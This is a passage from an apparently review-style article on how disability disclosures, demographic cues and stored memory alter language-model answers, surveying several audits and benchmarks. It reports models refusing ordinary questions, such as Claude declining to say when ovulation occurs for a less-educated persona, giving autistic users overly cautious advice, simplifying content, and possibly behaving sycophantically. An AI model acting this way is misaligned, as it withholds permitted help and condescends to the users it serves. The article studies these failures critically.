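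The tone score was 0.029 higher for cognitive disclosures, a small but statistically reliable difference. This difference may partly reflect what users asked for. In one of the earlier turns, a user with executive dysfunction (difficulty starting and organising tasks) wants help breaking a project into tiny steps. A model that keeps giving small steps in its next answer may be applying that request for too long, rather than treating the user as less intelligent.

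All five models showed a content loss, from 0.25 for GPT-OSS to 0.41 for Gemma. Content loss is also higher for models whose answers vary more from one sample to the next, so Gemma is not necessarily the most biased.

The researchers then tested five versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini from late 2025 on the 66 combinations of question and disclosure they had selected for large effects. Of the 30 worst results, 16 were about art. Ten followed a disclosure of deafness or hearing loss, eight of intellectual disability, and only two of blindness. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that models may assume blindness affects the format a user needs, while deafness affects how well a user understands. If so, that would be a serious mistake about deaf users, because being unable to hear does not make a written explanation harder to follow. The case is less clear for users with an intellectual disability,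 some of whom may want simpler language.

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering, accounted for eight of the 30 worst results. The researchers wonder whether reasoning sometimes makes the problem worse, but eight is weak evidence for this, since an equal split among the five versions would give each one six.

### Questions that mention a disability

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested the effect of mentioning a disability in a wider range of everyday questions. They wrote 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, then made nine versions of each, one for each category of disability, for another 2,106 questions. They put all of them to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

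Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the answers for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Two other programs scored the answers' emotional tone and how negatively they portrayed people. For each measure, Panda and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the version with the disability scored at least five percent lower.

On the quality grade, this share ranged from 23 percent for Phi-3.5-mini to 57 percent for the smallest Qwen model. It was 29 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 percent for GPT-4o. Among the disabilities, speech impairments had the highest share (48 percent) and sensory and cognitive disorders the lowest (36 percent). Emotional tone became more negative in 67 percent of pairs about hearing impairments. This may be weak evidence of the models' attitudes, because a program that scores words as positive or negative can rate an answer as more negative just for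 discussing barriers and impairments.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they leave out improvements. If a model's grades fell in 40 percent of pairs and rose in another 40 percent, the measure would still be 40 percent. The average grades are more informative, and for all 21 models they were significantly lower when the question mentioned a disability. The size of the problem is less certain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of pairs in which the quality grade fell is 45 percent in the main results but 58 percent in a test of the five-percent threshold.

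The main difficulty is that the disability is part of the question. One pair consists of a neutral question about what to know before going on a cruise and the same question for a traveller with a mobility impairment. A good answer to the second should be different, for example by covering cabins and shore excursions. In another pair, "How can AI improve diagnostics?" becomes a question about detecting conditions in patients with mental health disorders, which is a different subject. Some questions, such as how parents can support children with vision impairments, are not about the user's own disability.

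The *AccessEval* question in which the disability comes closest to being irrelevant asks how to plan an emergency fund "as a person with Speech Impairments". Saving money works the same way for someone with a speech impairment, but the wording invites a tailored answer, and a model that gave the standard advice might seem to have ignored part of the question. *AccessEval* therefore provides little evidence of overshadowing.

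These results are better evidence that models handle relevant disabilities poorly. In some answers, models recommended captions and sign language interpreters to people with impaired vision, or a screen reader to people with impaired hearing. These models associated disability with assistive technology but matched the technology to the wrong disability. Another answer recommended a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health disorders. The second version of a question is also more specialised than the first, so lower grades might be partly due to the question being harder.

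### Cautious advice to autistic users

Autistic people already use AI assistants for help with social situations. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes people who use ChatGPT to soften their emails, check messages for sarcasm and rehearse difficult conversations. Wohn and colleagues studied how social advice from these assistants changes when the user discloses autism.

The researchers began with 12 stereotypes of autistic people, including that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, unusually honest or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. For introversion, the user is invited to drinks after a tiring day and wonders whether to go. For poor social skills, the user wonders whether to comfort a friend after a break-up or suggest a therapist. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B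 and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype. The same six models then answered the scenarios.

Before testing the effect of disclosing autism, the researchers checked that each dilemma was relevant to its stereotype. They had the user state the trait ("I have poor social skills") or its opposite ("I have good social skills") and compared the models' recommendations. If the trait made no difference, a change after a disclosure of autism could hardly be due to that stereotype. The trait significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of 12 stereotypes and six models.

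The researchers then compared prompts that disclosed autism with prompts that did not mention it. Each model answered every scenario ten times in each of the four conditions, for a total of about 345,000 answers. Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. The changes were most consistent for four stereotypes.

| Stereotype | Choice | Advice after disclosure | Size of the gap |
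|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Accept or decline an invitation | Decline more often | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Obsessive | Stay with a favourite or try something new | Stay with the favourite more often | 0.33 to 0.73 |
| Uninterested in romance | Go on a date or stay at home | Stay at home more often | Up to 0.40 |
| Dangerous | Confront someone or let it go | Let it go more often | Up to 0.20 |

The disclosure made little difference in the dilemmas about low intelligence, meanness and honesty, where the gaps were 0.06 or less.

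The gap is the difference between the two rates at which a model recommends an option, divided by the higher rate. If *P*₁ is the rate with the disclosure and *P*₀ the rate without it,

gap = |*P*₁ − *P*₀| / max(*P*₁, *P*₀)

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest gap for invitations. It advised autistic users to decline in 892 of 1,200 answers (74.3 percent) and other users in 186 of 1,200 (15.5 percent). The gap is the difference between these rates divided by the rate for autistic users, or (0.743 − 0.155) / 0.743 = 0.79.

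This measure can mislead because it depends on which option the researcher counts. Counting the same answers by how often Claude advised users to accept, which fell from 84.5 to 25.7 percent, gives a gap of 0.70. Small rates can also produce large gaps. An increase from 1 to 2 percent gives the same gap, 0.5, as an increase from 40 to 80 percent. The plain difference of 59 percentage points is easier to interpret: for every 100 autistic users who asked about an invitation, Claude would tell about 59 more to decline than if they had not mentioned autism.

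Chance can't explain a difference of that size, but the form of the prompt may have added to it. The prompts with a disclosure began by saying the user had "the following attribute", which suggests that the attribute should influence the decision. Wohn and colleagues do not report a comparison with a neutral attribute, such as being left-handed. Mentioning a neutral attribute seems unlikely to make Claude decline so many more invitations, but the effect of mentioning any attribute might account for some of the smaller gaps. The comparison between a trait and its opposite does not have this weakness, since both prompts contain an attribute.

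The models also had to choose one of two options, although an assistant might normally suggest a third, such as going for half an hour. All six models are now old, so the audit can't show whether current ones are as cautious.

### Whether stereotypes explain the caution

One explanation is that a model responds to "I am autistic" as if the user had said "I am introverted." If so, disclosing autism should change the advice most in the same scenarios where stating introversion does. Wohn and colleagues tested this by calculating the correlation between the two effects across the 120 scenarios for each stereotype. A correlation of 1 would mean that the effects rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

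The correlation was substantial for some combinations of model and dilemma, at 0.55 for Claude in the dilemmas about invitations, 0.60 for Gemini in those about favourites and 0.77 for GPT-4o mini in those about creative ideas. But the average across all stereotypes was low for every model, ranging from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. In the dilemmas about dates and confrontations, disclosing autism changed the advice, but the change did not closely match the effect of the trait.

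Wohn and colleagues conclude that stereotypes explain only part of the change. A model might treat autism as a sign of vulnerability and recommend the safer option whatever the situation, which would explain why it advises against both confrontations and dates. Another possibility is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A model may respond as if an autistic user hopes for permission to stay at home.

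However, the low correlations are weaker evidence against stereotypes than they seem. Each scenario had only ten answers per condition. If a model recommends an option half the time, its rate in ten answers will typically be off by about 16 percentage points by chance. Errors of this size in both effects would pull the correlation towards zero even if a stereotype caused the whole change.

### What autistic people thought of the advice

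Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether such caution is protective or paternalistic. Each saw three charts of changed recommendations and three pairs of full written answers. The researchers had picked the charts to illustrate their findings, so the participants were reacting to clear cases.

In one example, a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out. One participant was furious and said such advice "could have really negative effects on the person". Another thought the advice made sense in that situation. A third noticed that models praised other users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in. Blending in this way resembles masking, the effort to hide autistic traits, which researchers have linked to poor mental health.

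The participants were more positive about how the models explained their advice. Several liked that the answers after a disclosure were more specific and suggested concrete steps, and one described the standard answers as "word vomit". Others found the tone after a disclosure cold or clinical, and some thought it condescending to assume that an autistic person needs extra instructions. The same disclosure may therefore make an answer clearer and its recommendation more timid. The main audit counted only which option the model chose, so it could not detect clearer explanations.

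Most of the 11 participants said they would disclose their autism when asking for personal advice, including some who had harshly criticised the examples. One decided during the interview to tell ChatGPT right afterwards. Another would recommend disclosure only with a warning that the advice would be conservative. Only one would not disclose, because it might change how the model phrased its answers. These choices suggest that users see benefits in disclosure, but the group was small, and two participants had never used a language model.

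### The burden on users

Upadhyay and colleagues describe three options for a disabled user who gets simplified answers: hide the disability, ask again for the missing detail, or accept the simplified answer. They call this an "inclusion tax". They did not measure how much extra work it involves or test whether a second request brings back the full content. In the Black-Scholes conversation, the model offered to go through the mathematics, so one more message might have been enough to get it.

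Asking again works only if the user notices that something is missing. Unlike the raters, who saw two answers side by side, a user sees only one. Someone who already knows the Black-Scholes equation will notice at once that it has been left out, but a student still learning the subject may take the comparison with an insurance policy for a complete answer. The students who most need the full explanation may therefore be the least likely to request it. Sending an extra message also takes more effort for some people. Two of the 12 participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* type slowly because of their disabilities.

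Users who hide their disability avoid the problem but lose useful formatting changes. Many participants in that study had found a compromise. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they had given it rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant mentions a screen reader or asks the assistant to leave out asterisks, and reveals little else. Another participant has told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair so that it can suggest accessible outings, but has never named the underlying condition.

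This compromise may not prevent simplification. The user in the Black-Scholes conversation said they needed help with a screen reader but never said they were blind. Upadhyay and colleagues found no sign that such practical requests are safer than plain statements of a disability. An instruction such as "no asterisks" reveals less than the name of a screen reader and might be safer, but they did not test one.

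Some of the autistic interviewees had a similar idea, and one suggested describing relevant traits, such as being logical and struggling in social situations, without mentioning autism. This would probably not make the advice bolder. In the experiment by Wohn and colleagues, stating a trait changed the advice in more combinations than disclosing autism did (64 compared with 36). But the advice would at least be based on a trait the user has, whereas many autistic people do not have the trait a model might assume.

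Another interviewee recommended asking every question twice, with and without the disclosure, and comparing the answers. This is counterfactual substitution done by the user. It doubles the amount the user has to read, and a single pair of answers can differ by chance, so the user may attribute a random difference to the disclosure.

Withholding information is easier for people who have other sources of help. The blind participant who reveals so little has a sighted spouse and pays for a service in which people describe images, and recognised that others lack these resources. Another participant, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, uses ChatGPT without an account so that it can't build a profile of them. They therefore have to explain both conditions again in every session where the conditions are relevant. They mention neither when asking for help with a bibliography, but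 before asking for feedback on their writing they explain the anxiety disorder and ask for constructive comments.

A model may not accommodate a need even after the user explains it. When this participant asked which jobs would suit someone with their needs, ChatGPT advised them to get better at handling criticism. In a description of them as an author "with" multiple sclerosis, a writing assistant changed "with" to "despite having". The participant had heard the same attitudes from people and thought the models had learned them from their training data. The fault in these cases was a prejudiced view of what the disability meant rather than overshadowing, because the disability was relevant or already part of the text.

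Users also have to check and correct the answers they get. A participant with a spinal cord injury had told ChatGPT exactly where the injury was and still got exercises that required using their wrists. Nine of the 12 participants either corrected such mistakes during the conversation or checked important answers, often with a sighted friend or relative. Most described the failures as annoying rather than hurtful, and four had experienced none related to their disability.

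## Race, gender, age and education, stated or inferred from writing

Users who never mention their race, age or education still leave clues to them in their writing. In the text that models learn from, groups of writers differ on average in vocabulary, dialect, names and choice of subject. Models are trained to predict the next word, and using these differences to infer something about the writer helps them do it. For example, a writer who mentions "my grandchildren" is more likely to mention retirement.

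Such clues can change an answer in two ways. The model may in effect place the user in a group and answer as it would anyone else in it, or the wording may make certain answers more likely without the model classifying the user at all. The second seems to have happened when Tonneau and colleagues tested how OLMo2-7B responds to dialect.

### How well models guess

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested three small models on 14,000 artificial conversations. In many of them, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to a particular group. All three models inferred gender and race from these topics, sometimes contradicting what the user had said. Gemma 2 inferred that one user was a woman after he asked about hobbies such as clothing design, although he had introduced himself as a man. Real conversations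 rarely contain so many stereotypes in a row.

A larger model can guess a good deal about users from a long history of real chats. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B read chat logs without names or other identifying details. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country of residence, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. But it relied on stereotypes, such as associating technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans. It mistook half of the women for men and about half of the Pakistani users for Americans or Britons, and it put nobody over 45 in the right age bracket.

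Models can infer much less from one conversation. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, guess seven attributes from each of 7,481 real conversations. It did better than a program that always names the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. It scored 59 percent for gender, compared with the program's 50 percent, and did no better than random guessing for education. Formal writing can also mislead models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, six leading models had to match three short texts to three people, and most confidently misjudged the item in which a young person wrote formally. An inferred attribute can therefore distort an answer even when the inference is wrong.

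### Real conversations before unrelated questions

Experiments on dialect often use artificial text. Tonneau and colleagues had a model translate their prompts into African American English, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cautions that its own prompts are not fully natural dialect. Kearney, Binns and Gal's *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* instead uses real conversations from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). That dataset contains 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 models, along with each person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and other details.

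Kearney and his co-authors paired each conversation with 534 questions on medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries. For example, a person might discuss religion with a chatbot and then appear to ask whether a two-day headache needs a doctor's visit. This produced about 4.3 million prompts for each of two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The models had to answer yes or no, or name a salary. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers read the probability of each answer directly, which avoids the noise of random sampling. A doctor checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on who was asking.

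The researchers report two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between a group and a reference group, such as women and men. *Bias* is a difference in a consistent direction across all the questions on a subject. Suppose a model is two percentage points more likely to tell women than men to see a doctor for half of the symptoms and two points less likely for the other half. If every difference is significant, its sensitivity is 100 percent and its bias is zero.

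On some subjects, the answers for Black and White users, or for women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions. For non-binary users, a small group in the data, the share of questions was around 10 to 20 percent. The table shows the main consistent differences.

| Subject | Direction of bias |
|---|---|
| Salaries | Both models suggested less to non-White than to White users. Llama suggested more to women than to men. Older users got lower figures. |
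| Medicine | Both models tended to send non-White users to a doctor more often than White users, except those of mixed ethnicity. Older users got this advice less often. |
| Law | Llama's answers favoured women and non-binary users more than men. Qwen's favoured Black users more than White users, and users of mixed ethnicity less. |
| Benefits | Both models told women and non-binary users less often than men that they were eligible. |
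| Politics | Both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary and Hispanic users, and more conservative answers to Black users. Older users also got more conservative answers. |

Some of these labels combine several attributes. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, and most of the participants from Africa were Black, so the researchers could not separate race from region. The results for Black users may therefore provide little evidence about Black Americans.

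The differences were small. The largest average salary difference was just over $400 a year, or half a percent of an $80,000 salary. For the other subjects, the charts show that gender and ethnicity changed the log odds of a "yes" by roughly 0.1 or less. An increase of 0.1 raises a probability of 50 percent to 52.5 percent. Sensitivity can still be high because each question was asked after each of thousands of conversations, enough to make even a difference of a percentage point or two statistically significant.

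### Whether identity explains the differences

A question counted as sensitive if its *p*-value was below 0.05, and the researchers describe no correction for multiple comparisons. If identity had no effect, about 5 percent of questions would still appear sensitive. Chance cannot explain a sensitivity of 50 percent, but it could explain a good part of the 10 to 20 percent for non-binary users. The bias analysis compared roughly 40 groups with their reference groups on five subjects and two models. Of these roughly 400 comparisons, about 20 would be significant by chance, so a single surprising result deserves little weight.

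The two models were often biased in the same direction. Across groups, the correlation between them was 0.68 in medicine and 0.81 in politics, but −0.52 in law. Where their results match, chance variation in one model's answers is a less likely explanation for the bias. However, both models were given the same conversations, so their results could also match because the groups happened to discuss different things.

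The choice of questions made differences easier to find in medicine and law. For each symptom, the researchers chose the duration and wording that made the model's answer most uncertain, and they chose the city for each legal question in the same way. A small effect changes a probability most when it is near 50 percent. An effect of 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points to a probability of 50 percent, but less than half a point to a probability of 95 percent. Many of these cases may also be borderline for a doctor, so a slightly different answer is not clearly a worse one.

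The larger problem is that the conversations differed in much more than style. In about 60 percent of them, people were asked to discuss their values or something controversial. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did. Some users may also have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not for its topic or the opinions in it. If a user has just argued for gun control, a model may answer the next political question more liberally because it is echoing that opinion, whatever the user's gender.

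Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this explanation on three other models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, with 50 questions on each of the five subjects. They used the same conversations and 26,521 others from India and the United States. They averaged the answers after each conversation before comparing groups, so that one conversation did not count as 50 independent results. Many group differences remained significant but small. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the other subjects, the average gap ranged from 0.7 percentage points in law to 2.2 in benefits, and the largest gap was 4.9. By contrast, the average salary in the answers differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

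Topic predicted the answers better than any demographic group did. Users who had talked about luxury travel got higher salary suggestions, and those who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. The next table shows the gap between Gemma's average salary suggestions for two users, depending on whether they shared a topic and a demographic group.

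| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A different topic widens the gap by $170 to $200, while a different group widens it by at most $25. But most of the gap remains when both are the same, so neither explains much of the variation in this dataset. This may be partly because the dataset has only 22 broad topics. The other dataset has 560, and there topics and other features of the text together explained 78 percent of the variation in Llama's salaries.

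Differences in how models treat groups can also come from what each group talks about. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps to explain why they get slightly lower salary suggestions. However, including topic in the analysis typically reduced the influence of group membership by only about 15 percent. A lower suggestion affects the person in the same way whether age or topic caused it, but the cause affects what they can do about it. They can leave an earlier topic behind by starting a new conversation, but their dialect will still show in their writing.

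### Making a model guess who is asking

A disability mentioned in a question can also change a model's guesses about the writer's other attributes. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the neutral and disability versions of the *AccessEval* questions. The models had to infer the writer's gender, income, education, culture and location from the question alone, with two options for each.

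For most models, mentioning a disability hardly changed how often they guessed, although the rate rose by 12 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B. The average for neutral questions was 59 percent. Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest rate, guessing in 97 percent of cases when the question mentioned a disability and 94 percent when it was neutral. Phi 4 Mini guessed in only 13 percent of cases with a disability and 15 percent of neutral ones.

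The content of the guesses changed. Llama 3.1 8B guessed "male" for 83 percent of neutral questions. Llama 3.3 70B guessed "male" only 15 percent of the time when the question mentioned a sensory or cognitive disorder. Llama 3.2 3B guessed "low income" for 93 percent of questions about mobility impairments, and the Ministral model did so for 41 percent. Guesses about education barely changed, apart from a modest fall in "high education" for learning and genetic disorders. The models also disagreed sharply. The smallest Qwen model always guessed "male", while the largest did so less than 10 percent of the time, so the guesses do not reflect a single shared stereotype.

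These results come from telling a model to guess. Hari and colleagues did not compare the guesses with ordinary answers, so the results don't show whether a model makes the same guess, or uses it, when a user asks how to save for emergencies. Some of the questions are about supporting a child, so a guess that the writer is a woman may also reflect an assumption about parents.

The attributes that a model infers best are not always the ones that most affect its advice. In tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, models inferred English proficiency better than any other attribute, yet their advice differed less between proficiency groups than between most other groups. OLMo's response to dialect suggests that the reverse also happens. To test whether a guess affects a model's answers, a researcher could compare its ordinary answers to two users who differ only in what the model guesses about them.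 If the answers are the same, the guess may raise a privacy concern, but it is not overshadowing.

### Early tests with biographies and names

Two studies from 2024 shaped much of this research, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, from a Russian village, who wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all did significantly worse on a test of common misconceptions when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker.

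Those biographies differ in style as well as education, so the researchers wrote another set with nearly identical language and hobbies, changing only the country and level of education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,000 science questions.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
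| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 was unaffected. Llama lost accuracy with every biography, and did about as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so most of its loss came from adding a biography at all. Only Claude showed a clear effect of the attributes themselves, with a gap of 25 percentage points between the more and less educated Iranian. Part of such a loss may come from refusals, which did not count as correct. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography.

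Some refusals had no reasonable basis. Claude would not tell one user when ovulation occurs and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. In other refusals, it imitated the user's way of speaking. Asked about a type of egg, it replied, "My schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things", apparently taking on the user's character instead of answering. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the user biographies in their study were caricatures and may have exaggerated the results.

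All three models are several generations old. Later tests with real conversations found that advice differed relatively little by education or English proficiency. Those tests used other models and measured advice rather than accuracy, so they do not show that the problem Claude had is gone. But they give no sign that ordinary writing by less educated users has an effect close to 25 points.

For OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, researchers took 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT users, gave the user a typically male or female name, or one typical of a racial group, and generated new answers with six OpenAI models. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two answers fitted a harmful stereotype, without being shown which name had produced which answer.

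Random variation can look like a stereotype. Suppose a request for project ideas leads to an engineering project half the time and a teaching project half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching, and in another quarter the reverse. The researchers therefore calculated

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit its reverse

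which is zero in this example. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1 percent on random prompts for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2 percent when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Before the final stage of training, which rewards preferred answers, models had rates roughly 3 to 12 times as high. For GPT-4o mini, the rate was also about twice as high when the name was in the chatbot's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions. ChatGPT wraps those instructions in a warning that they are irrelevant to most requests, which may explain the difference.

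The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race, but answers to women used slightly simpler language. The judge rated the answer to the woman as simpler in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 would mean no difference, though people often disagreed with it. The judge's stereotype ratings matched human ratings well for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but poorly for Hispanic names (0.34), so the results for race are less reliable.

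### Why real use gives smaller estimates

A rate below one in 1,000 and a sensitivity above 50 percent can both be right, because OpenAI's researchers counted pairs of answers with a difference that a judge found harmful, while Kearney and his co-authors counted questions with any detectable difference, however small, across thousands of conversations. A model that shifted every probability by one percentage point could have a sensitivity near 100 percent, although almost no user would get a different answer.

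Stress tests also make a cue more likely to matter by using questions where the model is about equally likely to give different answers, forcing it to choose between two answers, or describing the user in a way that few people describe themselves. Many real requests leave much less room for an effect. When OpenAI's researchers tested the request "What is 44:4" from a public collection of chats, the finished GPT-4o mini answered 11 for both a user named Melissa and a user named Anthony. An average over all requests includes many like this, so it is a poor measure of the risk for someone who asks whether to see a doctor.

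But the estimate from real use is probably too low in some respects. The researchers varied only names, not writing style or topic. The judge looked for harmful stereotypes, so it could miss a slightly lower salary or a less thorough explanation that fits no stereotype. OpenAI also used only the first message of each chat. In the later tests, which used conversations, what a user had already said could change an answer far more than their group did.

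## Whether stored profiles and memory make the problem worse

A user can normally drop an earlier topic by starting a new conversation, because the new prompt contains none of the old text. Memory features prevent this by saving facts from one conversation and adding them to later prompts. Tests from 2026 show that models with a user profile or retrieved memory bring up irrelevant facts far more often. The evidence that their answers also become less accurate is much weaker. However, a profile can narrow the advice a user gets even when the answer never mentions it.

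### How one disclosure reaches many later prompts

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared four memory systems that store information about the user in different ways. The simplest, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches a store of text for passages that resemble the question. Mem0 picks out important facts from conversations and merges them into short notes. MemU and MemOS organise their notes further, for example into a description of the person.

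When the user asks a new question, the system looks for stored items that resemble it. It converts the question and each item into embeddings, *q* and *h*, and calculates

similarity = (*q* · *h*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*h*‖)

The system then takes the items with the highest similarity, up to five in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Some items will always rank highest, even if nothing in the store is relevant to the question, so the system will return something unless it sets a minimum similarity or first checks whether it needs to search. A user profile involves no search, since the application can add it to every prompt.

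The selected items go into the prompt with the question. In one prompt that Hu and colleagues reproduce, a user asks for budgeting strategies that anyone can adopt. Long notes before the question describe her gender transition, her wish to adopt a child, her painting and the hobbies of the friend she had been talking to. The notes end with an instruction not to violate any of her preferences and to explain briefly how the answer respects them. A model that follows this instruction has to discuss her preferences in an answer about budgeting.

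In a hypothetical example, a user mentions depression once and then asks 200 unrelated questions, each in a new conversation. Without memory, none of those prompts contains the disclosure. If the application puts it in a user profile that is included in every prompt, all of them do. If it is one of 30 stored items and the system retrieves five for each prompt, an item appears in a sixth of the prompts on average, or about 33. If the system also stores the assistant's replies, an answer that needlessly mentions the depression adds another item about it.

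A profile can contain inferred attributes too, and a stored guess may be indistinguishable from a fact the user stated. Jiang and colleagues faced this problem when they built PersonaMem-v3 from records of social media use. A person who scrolls past a post may dislike it or just be in a hurry, so the team accepted a long-term preference only if at least 20 explicit actions, such as likes or saves, supported it. They required more evidence when it came from passive viewing.

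### Memory systems and unrelated questions

Hu and colleagues started with 20 people's long conversations from an existing dataset. A model wrote questions for each person, and human reviewers selected 1,700 of them. Of these, 882 test whether answers to related questions become repetitive, 400 test sycophancy, and 418 test irrelevant personalization, which is closest to overshadowing. In 318 of the 418, the question has nothing to do with the stored facts, as when a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. In the other 100, the question seems related to a stored fact that isn't relevant to the answer, as when a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover quickly.

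Six models answered the questions without memory and with each of the four systems. With memory, each model's overall score fell by between 26.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash with RAG) and 61.1 percent (Qwen3-235B with MemOS). The 61.1 percent figure may be too high. Hu and colleagues report an overall score of 31.6 for that combination, but its scores for the three types of item average 37.1, which would make the drop 54 percent.

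The next table shows the scores on the 318 unrelated questions, where 100 means no unnecessary personalization.

| Model | No memory | RAG | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 69.0 | 32.5 | 25.7 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.1 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 52.6 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9 | 73.0 | 32.2 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
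| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 70.9 | 38.3 | 26.9 | 33.7 |

Memory could only lower the score, because a model that knows nothing about the user has nothing to bring up. The size of the drop and the differences between memory systems are more informative than the drop's direction. RAG lowered the score least with every model.

The choice of questions makes the drop look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Reviewers compared answers with and without memory and kept a question only if they found the answer with memory inappropriate, which left 1,700 of 4,289 candidates. *OP-Bench* therefore shows how models behave on questions where memory had already led to an inappropriate answer, but it can't show how common such questions are.

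The instructions also encouraged personal remarks by telling the model to act as the user's friend and, "when relevant", to use the stored facts to make the reply personalized and engaging. An assistant with more neutral instructions might make fewer such remarks. The scores are approximate, because GPT-4o-mini assigned them and its ratings of irrelevance correlated at 0.68 with human ratings.

### What the attention measurements can show

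To find out why memory intrudes, Hu and colleagues looked at what the systems retrieved. Even for unrelated questions, the systems returned many items, most of them with low similarity to the question. Requiring a minimum similarity would remove many of these, but it would not solve the problem of bait questions, for which the items MemU retrieved had an average similarity of about 80 percent. The question about a friend's pulled muscle, for example, does resemble the stored notes about a basketball player, even though the friend is the one who is injured.

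Hu and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-8B. To compute the next token, a language model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much it draws on that token. The average memory token received more than twice as much attention as the average token of the question. The memory text's share of the total is even larger because it is usually much longer than the question. They call this "memory hijacking".

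However, attention is weak evidence of a cause. A token's effect depends on both its attention weight and the information that the weight multiplies, so a token with a large weight may contribute little to the answer. The study also did not compare the memory with a neutral text of the same length, such as a recipe, which might have drawn as much attention. The instructions to use the memory when relevant could explain some of the attention too.

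Comparing answers with and without memory shows that the added text causes the intrusions. To show that it does so through attention, a researcher would have to reduce the model's attention to the memory, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the intrusions disappear.

### The effect of a profile in every prompt

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user profile from that of retrieved memory. In their test, PRISK, 13 models answer the same questions under four conditions: no added information, a profile, retrieved memory, and both. Each profile covers ten attributes, including age, gender, education, profession, physical and mental health, and emotional state.

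The researchers tested for irrelevant personalization with factual questions, such as what GDP measures. GPT-5.1 rated each answer from 1 (heavy use of irrelevant attributes) to 5 (none), and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for seven of the models and the average of all 13.

| Model | No added information | Profile | Retrieved memory | Both |
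|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 97.3 | 100 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 86.3 | 100 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 60.0 | 91.4 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 40.1 | 84.8 | 52.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 26.5 | 99.3 | 33.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 15.6 |
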